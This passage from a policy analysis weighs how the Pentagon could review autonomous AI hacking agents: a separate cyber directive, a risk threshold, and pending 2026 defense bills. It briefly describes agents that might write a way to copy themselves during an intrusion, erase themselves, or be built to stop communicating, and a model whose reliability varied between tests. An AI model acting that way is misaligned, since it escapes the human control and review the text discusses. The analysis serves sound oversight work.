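That phrase could describe a hacking agent that wrecks a generator. But Bondar and Mande don't mention the cyber exclusion, and a wider definition of an autonomous weapon would not override it.

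Their proposal would matter more for software that commands several kinds of weapon, which they expect will eventually choose between kinetic and non-kinetic means. For example, a headquarters program might find an enemy radar and be able to respond with a missile or a hacking agent. Under the CSIS definition, the program would be an autonomous weapon because it could launch the missile on its own. Reviewers would have to examine how it chose between the two. If it chose the hacking agent, the directive would still not cover what the agent did next, because of the exclusion.

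It is unclear how much software the CSIS definition would cover today. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for targeting and battle management, but an official told Bloomberg that its AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV. Bondar and Mande also want the military to adopt this software faster. They call for better tools to evaluate it, but they don't estimate how many more senior reviews their definition would require.

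### A companion directive for cyber

The Pentagon could leave Directive 3000.09 unchanged and write a separate directive for autonomous cyber tools, which would avoid applying definitions written for missiles to malware. The new directive could specify that switching off a router's security software counts as an attack but that sending traffic through the router does not. It could also cover spying agents that might crash a server by accident. Deleting the cyber exclusion from Directive 3000.09 would not cover those agents.

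The deputy secretary would probably sign it, and could choose reviewers who understand hacking. A sensible panel might include the under secretary for policy, the research chief and a senior tester from outside Cyber Command. Cyber Command would need to advise the panel, but it should not have the deciding vote on its own agents.

The main weakness is that the people who build and use the tools would have a lot of influence over the rules, since few others know enough to write them. They might also persuade the Pentagon to classify the whole directive. Outsiders have argued for years about NSPM-13 without being able to read it, and the public similarly wouldn't know whether a secret cyber directive was very strict or almost empty. The Pentagon could avoid this by publishing the rules and keeping only the individual reviews secret, as it does for physical weapons.

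The legal requirements to report changes and waivers to Congress refer to Directive 3000.09 by name. If the Pentagon put its cyber reviews under a different directive, it could waive them without telling the committees, unless Congress changed the law.

### Review above a threshold

Most military hacking tools don't need review by three senior officials. The Pentagon could reserve senior review for agents that spread by themselves, affect infrastructure such as power or water, or choose their own targets. The 2024 framework already used versions of the first two criteria.

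| Agent | Spreads by itself | Affects infrastructure | Chooses targets | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disables one named server and cannot copy itself | No | No | No | No |
| Disables any air-defense server of a certain model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shuts down a substation that an operator named | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| ECHOTRIBBLE's agents, as the Army describes them | Yes | Depends on the network | Probably | Yes |
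| Puts false aircraft into a named radar server's data | No | No | No | No |

Deleting the exclusion would not bring the agent in the substation example under senior review, because an operator chose the target. The threshold would, because of the damage the agent could do.

The last row shows the opposite mistake. The agent has none of the three features, so it would escape review even though false radar data could cost lives. The Pentagon could add a fourth test for any agent likely to put lives at risk. But each added test would make the threshold harder to apply, and a long enough list would cover almost everything.

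Someone would also have to decide whether an agent was above the threshold. If the builders decided, they would have a reason to describe their agent as simple, but an independent tester could check their answer. Senior officials would then review only the agents above the threshold. They could approve these as a class, so that a new model wouldn't automatically restart the process.

The main weakness is that an AI agent's abilities can change after its builders finish it. An agent with no built-in way to copy itself might write one during an intrusion. The threshold should therefore depend on what the agent does under pressure in testing, not on what its builders intended. Testers may still miss a rare behavior, so agents just below the threshold would also need ordinary testing and firm limits.

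A threshold is arguably the best option for matching scrutiny to danger. It can also be combined with the others, since the Pentagon could put it in either directive and Congress could put it in a law.

### Legislation

A law would last longer than a directive because the next deputy secretary could not rewrite it. It could cover any tools Congress chose to name. Congress would also decide who had to approve an AI agent, though Pentagon officials would still conduct the reviews.

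On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act that would write the directive's review process for autonomous weapons into law, according to the Arms Control Association. The text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

The draft would spell out what human judgment involves in more detail than the directive does. Operators would need ways to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would need fail-safes for manual control. The military would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also set up a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

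The last two requirements would be especially valuable for hacking agents. The records would have to survive if an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE's erased itself. The database might have helped testers learn from each other's incidents in July 2026, if it had existed and covered the companies' agents as well as the military's.

But it is doubtful that the provisions cover cyber at all. The Coons-Reed bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) requires the Pentagon to sort "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that isn't exempt by how much human judgment it needs. Read literally, that phrase includes AI hacking agents, but the section's heading refers more narrowly to AI capabilities that support autonomous weapons. The sorting also depends on risks to the lives, safety and health of Pentagon personnel and on harm to civilians, so an agent that only erased an enemy's files might count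 as low-risk.

The draft's wording also suggests that the senators were thinking of physical weapons. It essentially bans using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), and most cyberattacks aren't lethal. If the law copied the directive's review process unchanged, it might also copy the cyber exclusion, which would then be harder to remove than it is now.

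Some of the requirements would suit hacking agents poorly even if they applied. The Coons-Reed bill calls for human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). Such a threshold may be workable for a drone that does the same job many times, but a hacking agent can look reliable in one test and not in another, as GPT-6 Astra did, so it is hard to know which result should count.

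The committee also used parts of Senator Mark Kelly's bill. The version on GovInfo requires a way to intervene "when appropriate given system design". The builders of an agent designed to stop communicating could argue that intervention was not appropriate for that design, so the law would need to require automatic limits for such an agent instead.

The House bill gives the Pentagon more freedom, because its instruction to update the directive covers many of the same issues but is less specific about the answers. A separate bipartisan House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would require human oversight of any "intentionally lethal use" of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). An agent that caused a blackout and accidentally killed hospital patients could fall outside the bill, because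 its use would not be intentionally lethal.

None of this is law yet. The committee sent the Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) to the full chamber on 15 June. The House narrowly passed its own version in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's that month to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong AI safeguards in the final act.

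Leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If Congress doesn't pass the act before the session ends in January, the bills will expire. Democrats, who will then control both chambers, could start again with the Coons-Reed language, but would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

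A law on cyber tools could be much narrower than the Senate's framework. Congress could require the Pentagon's quarterly report on legal reviews of cyber weapons to identify those that use AI, choose their own targets or can copy themselves. This would not require anyone to approve an agent, and it would miss tools that the lawyers don't treat as weapons. But the committees would learn roughly how many such agents there were, which they would need to know before designing a broader review.

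Legislation's main weakness is that Congress is slow to pass and correct laws. A definition written around today's agents could be out of date within a year or two. Enforcement is also uncertain. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has refused to follow some congressional directions in response to the fiscal 2026 act. Congress could withhold money, but it would first have to find out that the Pentagon had skipped the review of a secret hacking tool.
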